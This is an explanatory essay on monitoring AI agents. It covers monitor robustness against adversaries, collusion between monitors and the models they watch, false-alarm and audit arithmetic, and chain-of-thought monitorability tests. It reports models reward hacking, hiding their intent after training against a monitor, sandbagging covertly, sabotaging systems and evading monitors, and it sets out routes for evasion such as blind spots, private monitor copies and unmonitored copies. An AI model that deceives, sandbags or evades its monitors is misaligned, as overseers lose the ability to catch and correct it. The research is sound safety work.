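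Shlegeris thinks robustness matters most here because of what he calls concentrated failures, in which a few bad actions cause an unacceptable outcome. He disagrees with FAR.AI's argument because he reads it as claiming that poor robustness is a big problem in low-stakes settings too. Like Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, he thinks robustness is not very important when the stakes are low.

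Suppose developers train a customer service model using a reward model, and it learns that the reward model gives high scores to long, flattering replies. People who check a sample of the replies notice the problem and mark them down. The developers update the reward model, and the customer service model improves. Fixing the problem took some extra human feedback, and the replies were annoying for a while. But if an agent deletes a company's only copy of its records, later feedback can't restore them.

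FAR.AI accepts part of this. Its essay describes a driving system that someone has tricked into circling the block, which wastes the passengers' time but kills nobody. But it also warns that a model in training could learn to exploit a reward model faster than people can correct it, or could learn to fool the people as well. In the customer service example, the process works only because the reviewers can recognise a bad reply. If the model were writing security software, they might approve code with a serious flaw and reward the model for writing it. Whether a setting is low-stakes therefore depends on how much harm each error does and on whether people can spot and undo the errors in time.

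Shlegeris also points out that monitors have an advantage over public chatbots. Thousands of people can try to jailbreak a chatbot, and most lose little if they fail. A model that tries to jailbreak its monitor may get very few chances, because the developers will hopefully notice and respond. For example, they could shut the model down or train an activation probe to detect further attempts. He is not sure what this implies for research priorities.

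Dan Hendrycks, posting as Dan H, replied that he and his co-authors had written about this years before. He quoted the 2022 sentence on robust monitors and another on tripwires for early misaligned systems. Shlegeris answered that neither was closely related to his point. He took the first to be a version of FAR.AI's argument, which he thinks is wrong, and noted that the second came from a section on anomaly detection. Greenblatt disagreed about the first, pointing out that it begins with "Separately", which sets it apart from the rest of its paragraph. He assumed it was meant to cover AI adversaries and high-stakes monitoring.

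The original text mostly supports Greenblatt. The sentences before the one on monitors describe an AI system optimising its behaviour for another AI's score, which is close to FAR.AI's concern. The sentence on monitors then introduces a different reason for robustness. The Volkswagen comparison shows that Hendrycks and Mazeika also had AI adversaries in mind. But they don't describe a weak trusted model reviewing a stronger one, or consider how few attempts the stronger one might get. Shlegeris's post adds those details to an existing requirement.

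Hendrycks also said he had become more optimistic. He said that progress on images was still extremely slow, but that robustness in language models now looked much more tractable and a paper, which he didn't name, would be out very soon. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou et al., 2024), which appeared around that time, describes a way to train a model so that its internal activity changes when it starts to produce harmful output. A probe can detect the change and stop the output, so the method could also support a monitor.

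In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) soon reported that a modified attack defeated circuit breakers every time. The attack required access to the model's internal numbers, which an ordinary user would not have, so the method might still help against weaker adversaries.

Later evidence gives Hendrycks's optimism some support. According to the UK government's December 2025 announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, the time expert testers needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, roughly a 40-fold improvement. The testers still bypassed every system's safeguards. Hours of expert work may deter a casual user, but an adversary with a large budget can afford much more. Monitors need their own robustness tests, and detectors that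 do well on ordinary data have often done much worse against attackers.

### How adversaries differ

The same monitor could be robust enough for one adversary and far too weak for another. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) distinguishes between several kinds of attacker who use web pages to mislead AI agents. The non-adaptive attacker doesn't know which defence is in place and uses a fixed page. The adaptive attacker can test and revise the page over up to ten rounds, and may see the defence's explanation of what it found. Another attacker reuses pages developed against a different agent, without any practice on the target.

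The table compares some adversaries a monitor might face. The entries for AI adversaries describe plausible conditions, since the actual conditions depend heavily on how a developer sets up the system.

| Adversary | Number of tries | Knowledge of the monitor | Feedback after failure | Cost of being caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside human attacker | Often many | Ranges from none to full details | Often a refusal, sometimes an explanation | Perhaps a lost account |
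| Monitored model at work | Few, if staff notice and respond | Whatever it learned in training or can find while working | Often only a blocked action | Shutdown, retraining or closer monitoring |
| Monitored model with a private copy of the monitor | Almost unlimited practice, but few real attempts | Potentially complete | The copy's full output | None during practice, unless staff discover it |
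| Training process that penalises flags | Often thousands or more | None needed | A score for each attempt | None |
| Wang and colleagues' Go adversary | As many practice games as its trainers could afford | Could query the network but not see its internal numbers | The result of every game | None |

Shlegeris argues that a model will get few tries at attacking a monitor. The main threat to this argument is a scenario he has described, in which a model starts an unmonitored copy of itself inside a company and uses it to prepare an attack on the trusted monitor. The monitored model then needs only one real attempt. Making a monitor robust therefore includes keeping its internal numbers away from the models it watches and preventing those models from running programs that nobody is watching.

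Developers can also make the monitor harder to practise against. Shlegeris suggests varying its instructions at random, so that an attack has to work on many versions. Hendrycks and colleagues thought that defending a system might be practical if it isn't public and the attacker can query it only a few times, or not at all. But secrets can leak, and some attacks succeed on systems unfamiliar to the attacker, so secrecy can't be the only protection.

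How many times an AI can attempt an attack depends partly on what happens after a failure. In Shlegeris's simple model of concentrated failures, an attempt can succeed, fail and be caught, or fail without anyone noticing. Unnoticed failures are dangerous because the AI can try again. If it keeps attacking, the outcome depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed compared with being caught. A monitor that is far from perfect can therefore add a lot of safety if the developer investigates suspicious failures.

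Outside attackers are harder to discourage. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for attacks that hide instructions in the material an agent reads, automatically adapts its attacks to the defence it is testing. If developers retrain a detector on those attacks, the benchmark can search for new ones. In its tests, the most robust systems restricted where an agent could get the information it used in each command, instead of trying to recognise malicious text. In the invented billing case, such a rule might allow the agent to take passwords only from an approved store. The agent then couldn't use the password in the old backup, even if it had a convincing explanation for doing so.

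A monitor would need to be exceptionally robust to stay reliable when a model is trained directly against it, because training gives the model so many attempts and a score after each. Keeping the monitor's output out of training may be easier, but developers then lose one way to correct the misbehaviour it finds.

When a model is deployed, control researchers often plan for a very capable adversary. Shlegeris says he has often assumed in his own work that the model always tries to subvert the safety measures, knows exactly what they are, can coordinate across all its copies, and can choose to attack only once in 10,000 opportunities. A monitor that passes a test under all these assumptions offers strong protection, but one that fails may still be worth using, because Shlegeris doesn't think most of the risk from misalignment comes from situations where they all hold. Many misaligned models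 could be bad at choosing strategies, or misbehave only some of the time.

### Would a monitor collude with the model it watches?

All of this assumes that the monitor will try to report the danger it detects. Woodside and Hendrycks list the objection that two intelligent agents that can reason about each other will necessarily collude, whatever their goals. If so, robustness would be irrelevant, because the monitored model would not need to fool a monitor that saw the danger and chose not to report it.

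The objection is too strong as stated, because two agents can understand each other perfectly and still have incompatible goals, as chess opponents do. A monitor whose goal is to catch misbehaviour has no obvious reason to help hide it. Even if both systems were misaligned, their goals might differ, and Greenblatt has suggested that some misaligned AIs might cooperate with people against other AIs if people offered them a reasonable deal. Collusion is more plausible when the monitor is a copy of the model it watches, because the two probably have similar goals and may make similar decisions without exchanging messages.

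Trusted monitoring tries to avoid the problem by using a model that developers have good reason to think is not scheming, often because it is too weak to scheme. A weak monitor, though, may be easier to fool and may not understand what a much stronger model is doing. A stronger monitor would understand more, but developers might have less reason to trust it. They could use both, so that a dangerous action has to get past one monitor that is hard to fool and another that is unlikely to collude.

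Woodside and Hendrycks argue that honesty and transparency research could make it harder for a stronger monitor to collude with the system it monitors, since two systems will struggle to keep a secret if they answer questions truthfully or if people can read their internal activity. Neither field's methods are reliable enough yet to rule out collusion, but even a moderate chance of exposure would make it riskier for both systems.

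Developers can also arrange the work to make collusion difficult. In a comment on *Buck's Shortform*, the researcher Carl Shulman recalls ideas from the early 2010s for getting useful answers from untrusted AI systems. One was to question several systems separately about weaknesses in the security arrangements. If one system conceals a weakness that another reports, the developers learn of both the weakness and the concealment. Another was to give the systems staged opportunities to report bad behaviour and see whether they did. Shulman compares the problem to governments' efforts to stay in power, which depend heavily on keeping potential rebels from coordinating.

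Shlegeris suggests watching for a more specific warning sign, whether one copy of a model will accept a worse evaluation of its own work so that another copy gets a better one. Copies that do this would be more likely to protect each other from monitoring. He also proposes adding known bad material to what a monitor reviews and checking that the monitor flags it. This would expose a monitor that an attacker has disabled, and could expose one that is deliberately failing to report problems. But a monitor capable enough to collude might recognise the planted material and flag only that.

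## The arithmetic of false alarms, missed cases and lead time

Even a monitor that nobody is attacking can bury its reviewers in false alarms, because misbehaviour is rare. What matters most to a reviewer is precision, the share of flags that point to real misbehaviour. Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. A share b × r of all sessions is bad and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless and flagged, so

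precision = br / (br + (1 − b)f)

Suppose a developer runs a million sessions, of which 20 are bad, and has a monitor with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The monitor flags 19 of the bad sessions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Its precision is about 0.2%, so a reviewer has to review more than 500 flagged sessions for each bad one.

Perfect recall would catch only one more real case. Halving the false positive rate would remove 5,000 false alarms. For half of its flags to be correct, the monitor could wrongly flag only about one in 53,000 harmless sessions.

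Computer security researchers faced this problem long before AI agents existed. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) studied software that searches a network's logs for break-ins. Its example is a small site that each day produces a million log records and suffers two break-ins, each affecting ten records, which is also a base rate of 20 in a million. Even if the software caught every break-in, only 66% of its alarms would be real at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, and about 2% at a rate of 1 in 1,000. Several of the detectors the paper reviewed had false positive rates between ten and a thousand times too high.

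### Alarm fatigue

Axelsson expected low precision to teach a security officer to ignore the alarms, even if there were few enough to investigate them all. This is called alarm fatigue, and hospitals have measured it for years. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) recorded every alarm from 461 intensive care patients over 31 days. There were more than 2.5 million alarms, and the audible ones came to 187 per bed per day. Nurse researchers checked 12,671 of the heart rhythm alarms and found that 88.8% were false. The precision of those alarms, 11.2%, was still about 60 times that of the flags in the example above.

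Drew and colleagues also describe a patient whose monitor sounded several low heart rate alarms before a cardiac arrest. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them, and a federal investigation concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the patient's death.

However, staff don't ignore all alarms equally. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports a study in which nurses took 1.2 minutes to respond to alarms for lethal heart rhythms and 10.4 minutes for other conditions. The number of non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time, which counts against the simplest account, that each false alarm slows the response to the next. An AI developer could make use of the faster response to serious alarms by ranking flags by potential harm.

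People also miss more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports an experiment in which people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when they appeared in half the images, and 30% when they appeared in 1%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners are susceptible too, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. If reviewers of AI sessions missed 30% of the real cases the monitor flagged, they would catch about 13 of its 19 hits. The exact figure may not carry over, because reading a log is different from searching an image, but a developer who measures only the monitor will overestimate how much the whole system catches.

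More direct evidence comes from coding agents that ask people to approve their commands. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall. They refused about 17% when the command appeared early in a session, but only about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual.

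### Filtering in stages

A second monitor can greatly reduce the reviewers' work. Suppose the developer passes every flag from the first monitor to a second one with the same error rates, and the two make errors independently. The second monitor keeps 18 of the 19 real cases and about 100 of the 10,000 false alarms. Precision rises from 0.2% to about 15%. Each stage multiplies the odds that a flag is real by r/f, which is 95 here.

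But this lowers recall from 95% to about 90%. The developer could instead raise an alarm when either monitor flags a session, which catches more cases but roughly doubles the false alarms. The table shows the expected results for the same million sessions.

| Arrangement | Bad sessions flagged, out of 20 | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 19 | 10,000 |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 18 | 100 |
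| Either can flag, independent errors | 19.95 | 19,900 |
| Either arrangement, identical errors | 19 | 10,000 |

If the monitors make identical errors, the second adds nothing. Most real pairs share some errors but not all. For example, both might tend to flag any session that involves passwords. If the second monitor confirmed 40% of the first one's false alarms, reviewers would receive 4,000 of them instead of 100.

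Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that pairs of models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. Two models from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same wrong answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong.

*Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity* (Jha, 2026) measured this directly for monitors, using 24 models and a set of computer programs, some with deliberately hidden faults. Better monitors agreed with each other more, apparently because they recognised the same real faults. As the monitors in a group improved, combining them gave less of an advantage over using the best one alone. Choosing monitors from different model families did not measurably improve detection. These results suggest that a developer should look for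 a better monitor before looking for a more varied set. However, the study used single pieces of code, and the results might differ for long agent sessions.

Anthropic also ran its automated classifier on the same 1,053 commands as its testers, which allows another check for overlap in their errors. The classifier blocked 937 commands and missed 116. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16 of those 116, but they refused 6. Stopping a command whenever either the tester or the classifier rejected it would therefore have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to only 943.

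Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the two stages of that classifier. A fast filter judges an action before it runs, and a slower stage that reasons in text re-examines whatever the filter flags. The filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, false positives fell to 0.4% but misses rose to 17%. Anthropic measured these combined rates on the full pipeline, which avoids assuming that the stages' errors are independent. They may not be, because the stages read almost the same prompt. The 17% comes from only 52 real dangerous actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

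At a false positive rate of 0.4% per action, a session with 200 checked actions has a 1 − 0.996²⁰⁰, or about 55%, chance of at least one false alarm if the errors are independent. A rate per action therefore can't be compared directly with a rate per session. Anthropic makes these errors tolerable by telling the agent why it was blocked and letting it try another approach. The system stops the agent and calls in a person only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session.

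### Repeated attempts and blind spots

An agent that misbehaves more than once gives the monitor more chances. If the monitor catches each attempt with probability p, and the attempts are independent, all n of them escape with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.5 and n = 5, the chance of catching at least one attempt is 97%, so a monitor that misses half of all attempts will probably still expose an agent that keeps misbehaving in ordinary ways.

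If an adversary keeps to a blind spot where p = 0.02, however, the chance of catching at least one of five attempts falls to about 10%, and reaching 95% takes about 150 attempts. On average, 49 attempts succeed before the first catch, compared with one when p = 0.5. Catching the fiftieth attempt is of little use if a single success can cause irreversible harm.

Even this may be too optimistic, because repeated attempts are often not independent. A monitor that always gives the same activity the same score will miss every later copy of an attack if it missed the first.

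A monitor's average recall can hide such a blind spot. Suppose 95% of the cases in a test set are familiar kinds of misbehaviour and 5% are an unusual kind. A monitor that catches 99.9% of the familiar cases and 2% of the unusual ones has an average recall of 95%, the same as in the million-session example, but its recall is 2% against an adversary that keeps to the unusual kind.

The average also depends on which misbehaviour the evaluators choose to test. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) tests a monitor that OpenAI had previously used in production. The study keeps the monitor and the monitored model fixed, varies how the model misbehaves, and finds that the measured miss rate changes as a result. Evaluators can't simply choose a realistic behaviour to test, because before deployment they have no examples of the harmful behaviour that this particular agent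 might produce.

Anthropic's published miss rates for its classifier also vary. It missed 17% of the real dangerous actions, 5.7% of artificial attempts to leak data and 11% of the commands in the tester study. Apollo Research, a safety company, then attacked it with artificial misbehaviour inserted into real coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of these attacks before Anthropic strengthened it and 7% afterwards. Part of the variation may come from changes to the classifier between tests, but none of these figures can be treated as its overall miss rate.

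A developer has to search for a monitor's worst case, and can have a red team look for the kind of misbehaviour the monitor catches least often. The developer can then report recall on that kind alongside average recall. The true worst-case recall may be lower, since the red team might not have found the worst case.

### What random audits can establish

Developers can also look for misses by having people examine randomly chosen sessions that the monitor passed. Suppose they audit n sessions and find no misbehaviour. If a share m of all passed sessions were bad, the chance of this clean result would be (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for m gives an upper bound, with 95% confidence, of roughly

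m ≤ 3/n

After 3,000 clean audits, the bound is 0.1%. That still allows 1,000 missed sessions in a million.

Medical researchers use this "rule of three" for side effects that nobody observed in a drug trial. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* warns that finding no cases doesn't mean a drug is harmless, and recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked. The same question applies to audits. If auditors recognise only 70% of the misbehaviour they read, the bound after 3,000 clean audits rises to about 0.14%, or 1,400 sessions in a million.

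The bound is also easy to confuse with the miss rate that monitor tests usually report. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for AI monitors, defines the miss rate as the share of misbehaviour that a monitor fails to identify, which is 1 minus recall. An audit instead puts an upper bound on the share of passed sessions that are bad. When misbehaviour is rare, that share can be tiny even if the miss rate is high. Suppose the monitor in the million-session example broke and flagged nothing, so that it missed all 20 bad sessions. An audit of 3,000 random sessions would still have about a 94% chance of finding nothing wrong. The developer would need to audit 150,000 sessions and find none bad just to bound misses at 20 in a million.

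Planted sessions with known misbehaviour measure recall much more efficiently. If a monitor flags all of 3,000 planted sessions, its miss rate for that kind of misbehaviour is probably below 0.1%. The result doesn't extend to kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to plant.

Random audits are more useful against frequent misbehaviour, including misbehaviour that the monitor misses. If people audit 5% of sessions and an agent misbehaves in 60 of them, the audit has about a 95% chance of including at least one of those 60. The agent can't lower that chance by learning what the monitor misses, as long as it can't predict which sessions people will read. It could still try to make its actions look innocent to the auditors.

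### Nines of reliability

Hendrycks and Mazeika use a scale of nines, where a success probability p corresponds to k = −log₁₀(1 − p) nines. A monitor with 95% recall has about 1.3 nines, but it has less than 0.01 in a blind spot where its recall is 2%.

Nines add up when layers of protection fail independently. If either of two monitors can raise the alarm and each has 1.3 nines of recall, together they have 2.6, which is the 99.75% recall in the table. If they miss the same cases, the pair still has only 1.3. Adding the nines of several safeguards without checking for shared errors can therefore make a system look much safer than it is.

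Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that extra nines remain valuable at high levels of reliability. In their simple model of a permanent catastrophe, each one makes the average time before a catastrophe ten times longer. But each extra nine also takes ten times as many trials to support. By the rule of three, a claim of three nines (99.9% reliability) needs about 3,000 trials without a failure, and a claim of six needs about 3 million.

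The chance of at least one failure also grows with the number of sessions. A system that is 99.9999% reliable per session fails once in a million sessions on average and has about a 63% chance of failing at least once over a million sessions.

### Lead time

A correct alarm prevents harm only if it arrives early enough. Measuring from the moment the misbehaviour begins, the condition is

detection time + response time < time to irreversible harm

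Detection time includes any delay before the monitor reads the activity. Response time includes the wait for a reviewer, the review and the time to stop the agent.

The monitor in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* reads a session only after the agent has finished. It could interrupt a plan that stretches over several sessions, but it can't prevent harm that the agent completes in one. OpenAI's 30-minute limit for judging an alarm might likewise be short enough to stop a slow theft of data, but not a deletion that takes seconds. Automated systems can do a lot of damage in half an hour. In the 2010 Flash Crash, which Hendrycks and colleagues cite, trading programs reacted to one another and erased a trillion dollars of stock value within minutes.

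False alarms use up lead time because real cases have to wait behind them. If each review takes ten minutes, the 10,000 flags from the single monitor need about 1,670 hours of work, and the 118 flags from the two-stage system need about 20 hours. If the million sessions take place in one day, keeping up with the flags requires more than 200 full-time reviewers for the single monitor and three for the two-stage system.

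Waiting for more evidence reduces false alarms but delays the response. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* points out that acting on every signal is costly and ignoring the signals makes the detector useless, so it proposes waiting-time policies. For AI agents, the right wait depends on what the agent could do in the meantime. An agent that can only edit a draft can safely continue while a second monitor checks it, but one about to delete a database can't.

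Developers should count the cases they catch in time. If the monitor flags 19 of 20 bad sessions but staff can stop only 12 before the harm is done, the system prevents 60% of the harmful outcomes, even though the monitor's recall is 95%.

A developer can meet the condition by checking an action before it runs, as Anthropic's classifier does, or by slowing the harm. Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend loose coupling, which means connecting the parts of a system so that a failure in one doesn't immediately spread to the others. The company in the billing example could hold every deletion for a day before making it permanent, which would give a reviewer who took an hour to respond enough time to stop it.

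The first response to an alarm can also be automatic if it is reversible and causes little disruption. A developer might pause a session after a single flag and wait for a second monitor or a person to review it before shutting the agent down. At 0.2% precision, though, nearly every pause would interrupt harmless work, so this is practical only if pauses are short or the agent can easily switch to another task.

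## Experiments with monitors that read a model's reasoning and actions

In an influential experiment from March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used a weaker language model to monitor a stronger one for reward hacking on coding tasks. The monitor caught more of the cheating when it could read the stronger model's chain of thought than when it saw only the actions.

A model's reasoning can state its misbehavior openly. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of a model that wrote "Let's hack" and one that explained it was transferring money because a website had told it to.

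Baker and colleagues also found that training a model against the monitor can teach it to keep cheating while hiding its intent. OpenAI now tries to avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought, according to *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

### Why the reasoning is readable, and why that may not last

Korbak and colleagues wrote about monitorability, which is how well a monitor can predict a model's behaviour from the information available to it, especially the chain of thought. The group consisted of around forty researchers from competing AI companies, nonprofits, universities and UK AISI. It included Baker, as well as Hendrycks, Shlegeris and Greenblatt, who had disagreed about robust monitors the year before.

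A model may write out its reasoning from habit, or because it can't do the task otherwise. Habit is the weaker basis for monitoring, since a model that learns about the monitor could stop writing its reasoning out. The need to write reasoning out comes from the design of the transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all leading language models. For each token, a transformer passes information through a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row. To take more steps, it has to write down intermediate results and read them back, as a person does with long multiplication on paper. These notes are normally in language that people understand, because models learn from human writing.

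The argument shows that some reasoning will appear in the text when a task is hard, but not that the incriminating part will appear. A model could write out the technical steps of a plan without mentioning the motive. Some dangerous actions, such as deleting a database, also need very little reasoning.

Korbak and colleagues called the opportunity to monitor reasoning fragile because ordinary decisions about training or design could end it. Rewarding only correct answers does nothing to keep the reasoning legible, so more of this training might let it drift away from English. Grading the reasoning directly, even just to make it shorter or more polite, could make it a less accurate record of the model's thinking. Grading only the final answer also carries some risk, because the same network writes both and habits learned for the answer may spread to the reasoning. A new design might also let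 models do long reasoning in their internal numbers without writing anything.

A change of design doesn't always have this effect. DiffusionGemma is a language model that writes text in blocks, whereas most models write one token at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) reports that it was about as monitorable as Gemma, a conventional model. But in these tests DiffusionGemma still wrote its reasoning as a sequence of many blocks, so the comparison provides little evidence about a model that reasons without text.

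Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build standard tests of monitorability, publish the results in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) and consider the scores when deciding whether to train or release a model. If monitorability fell during training, for example, a developer might go back to an earlier version. But they thought a developer might reasonably accept a model that was slightly harder to monitor if grading its reasoning made it much better aligned. They also declined to recommend showing the reasoning to users, because embarrassing passages would create pressure to train models to produce reasoning that looks safe.

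### Measuring monitorability

OpenAI introduced a test suite in December 2025 and released most of its datasets in April 2026. In each test, a model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what the model did. In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, such as adding a hint to an exam question, and the monitor judges whether the change affected the answer. In a process test, the task has only a few possible solutions, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took. In an outcome-property test, the monitor judges a measurable feature of the result, such as whether a program cheats.

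The score is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines it as the monitor's recall multiplied by the share of harmless cases that it correctly leaves alone. With recall r and false positive rate f,

g-mean² = r × (1 − f)

A monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0 despite its perfect recall, and one that flags nothing also scores 0. The highest expected score for a monitor that flags cases at random is 0.25, which comes from flagging half of them.

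This formula doesn't include the base rate, so the single monitor in the million-session example would score 0.94 even though nearly all its flags were false alarms. A high g-mean² therefore means that there is evidence a monitor can find, but the developer still has to work out whether the alarms would be manageable.

Scoring a monitor is more complicated in intervention tests, because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose it gives that answer in 6 of 30 attempts without the hint and in 24 of 30 with it. The hint raised the rate from 20% to 80%, so it accounts for about 18 of the 24 answers, but nobody can tell which 18. A fair score therefore can't require the monitor to flag all 24. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes the target as counterfactual, meaning that it depends on what the model would have done without the hint.

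Chance can also distort the score. A hint that has no effect will appear to have one about half the time because of random variation, and the monitor will then seem to have missed an influence that never existed. Guan and colleagues now divide each set of 30 attempts at random. They use 18 attempts with the hint and 18 without it to decide whether the effect is clearly larger than chance, and calculate the score from the remaining 12 of each. A rise from 7 to 9 hinted answers out of 18 is too small to count under their rule, while a rise from 7 to 13 is enough. Using the same attempts for both steps would favour questions where chance had exaggerated the effect.

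This correction changed the interpretation of one of OpenAI's own results. During a large training run, the model mostly stopped sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on a test of that behavior, which left the monitor little sandbagging to detect. Before the correction, this had looked like a drop in monitorability, as though the model was learning to hide what it was doing.

The same problem limits what testers can learn from the suite about well-behaved models. DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on the one outcome-property test available to its testers, so they had no cases to score. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes a less resource-intensive method that doesn't require staging misbehaviour. A general-purpose language model rates the reasoning for legibility and for coverage, or how much of the necessary reasoning it contains. But reasoning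 can be a clear and complete account of a coding task and still leave out why the model chose a suspicious method.

Guan and colleagues distinguish monitorability from faithfulness, which requires the chain of thought to reflect the model's whole computation. A chain of thought that leaves out 2 × 2 = 4 during long multiplication is not fully faithful, but a monitor that can supply that fact can still follow every step. They consider complete faithfulness too strict a requirement, and hard or impossible to measure.

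Other developers have begun to use the suite. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies it to a new model and compares the results with those of GLM-5.3-Flash, chosen partly because it shows its full chain of thought. Outsiders can't make the same comparison with a model whose developer keeps its reasoning private.

### When developers graded the reasoning by accident

In May 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had broken its own rule by letting some graders, which are language models that score a model's work, read the chain of thought during training. It found the problem when it ran a system it had built to detect such mistakes on past training. Its staff concluded that the damage was probably small, and shared a draft of their report with outside researchers before publishing it.

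Redwood Research mostly agreed in its outside assessment, *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. OpenAI's two main lines of evidence were that access to the reasoning made no easily measured difference to the graders' scores, and that the models' monitorability stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The reviewer judged that this evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the disclosure would otherwise have caused.

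These checks could still miss effects that are too small or too specific. Suppose a model mentions a desire for power in 0.1% of the affected training sessions, and the grader marks it down only in those. The affected grader scored 1.5% of the sessions for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, so that would be about 15 sessions in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, which seems to be an arithmetic error.) The model might learn to stop mentioning its goals without changing anything the test suite measures.

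A monitor might still catch such a model trying to do harm, because the model's reasoning about the harmful action would be as readable as before. But the developers would lose an early sign that something was wrong. The reviewer estimated perhaps a 3% chance that the training had suppressed this kind of evidence.

It is hard to rule out because the training runs are so large. The reviewer guessed that the model might have trained on ten trillion tokens. If 1.5% of those were affected, and the reasoning changed 1% of the scores, the scores would have changed for 1.5 billion tokens. OpenAI had run experiments that deliberately put pressure on the chain of thought, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model had. It found no substantial change in the properties it measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded, but a tendency to mention bad goals might respond to training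 at a different speed.

Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a similar error at Anthropic, which exposed about 8% of chains of thought to the reward signal and affected three Claude models. An earlier error had affected one of the same models. The OpenAI review warns against focusing only on such accidents, since developers also train new models on the output of old ones, and the new models could inherit whatever the old ones had learned to leave out.

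### The fall in GPT-6 Astra's monitorability

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial fall in chain-of-thought monitorability. OpenAI compared Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, using monitors given only the reasoning, only the actions and outputs, or everything.

When nobody encouraged the models to hide anything, Astra scored lower than Sol with the reasoning-only monitor at most lengths of reasoning, mostly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes almost nothing. The gap narrowed at greater lengths but remained on a few tests. On one set of health questions, a change in the prompt shifted Astra's answers, but it justified them in its reasoning as if it had reached them independently.

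Astra scored higher than Sol with the actions-only monitor, but part of this improvement is misleading. In one test where both models leaked the same confidential figures, Astra scored higher because it concealed the leak less well. Astra was generally less monitorable than Sol with the monitor that saw everything, which is the kind OpenAI uses.

OpenAI also measured how well a model can control its own chain of thought on request, for example by using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5. A model that can control its reasoning this way might also be able to keep evidence of misbehavior out of it. But *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared control with monitorability in 12 models and found that the relationship depended on which kind of control and which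 monitorability test the researchers chose.

UK AISI's results support the same conclusion. Astra followed instructions about its reasoning in 93% of samples, compared with 48% for Sol. Without writing any reasoning, Astra had a 50% success rate on maths problems whose difficulty UK AISI put at 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for Sol. Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, which would inflate the 30.9-minute figure. UK AISI didn't test whether the model could evade a monitor.

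OpenAI did, mostly by telling Astra to misbehave and removing that instruction from what the monitor saw. The table shows the main results.

| What OpenAI asked Astra to do | Monitor that read only the reasoning | Monitor that also saw the actions |
|---|---|---|
| Take a planted temptation, with no mention of a monitor | Caught every case | Caught every case |
| Take it after learning that a monitor reads the reasoning | Recall fell substantially | Caught every case |
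| Fail multiple-choice questions on purpose and hide it | Recall below 11% (nearly 100% for Sol) | Recall close to zero, for Sol as well |
| Fail software tasks on purpose and hide it | Recall of zero | Recall of 2.1% |
| Sabotage a copy of OpenAI's own systems and hide it | Astra evaded it much more often than Sol | Almost no evasion of a monitor tuned for high recall |
| Solve a hard maths problem secretly during coding work | Not the main comparison | Caught every case |

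Seeing a model's actions helps a monitor greatly when the misbehaviour leaves a trace. But a deliberately wrong answer looks just like a mistake, so a monitor without the model's reasoning has almost no evidence to tell them apart. OpenAI concluded that if Astra sandbagged covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". This also weakens other safety tests, because a model that can hide sandbagging could appear less dangerous than it is. The monitorability suite is also vulnerable, since the monitor's recall fell when OpenAI told Astra to be less monitorable on one of the suite's coding tests.

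The maths result is more reassuring, because Astra needed written reasoning to solve these problems and couldn't disguise it. OpenAI suggested that evasion may therefore be largely limited to tasks that don't need written reasoning. But it may also be possible on some tasks that do. The monitor was looking specifically for irrelevant maths, whereas a harmful plan can include a lot of reasoning that would be equally useful for honest work. For example, a model could write down which servers hold the backups without writing down what it plans to do with that information.

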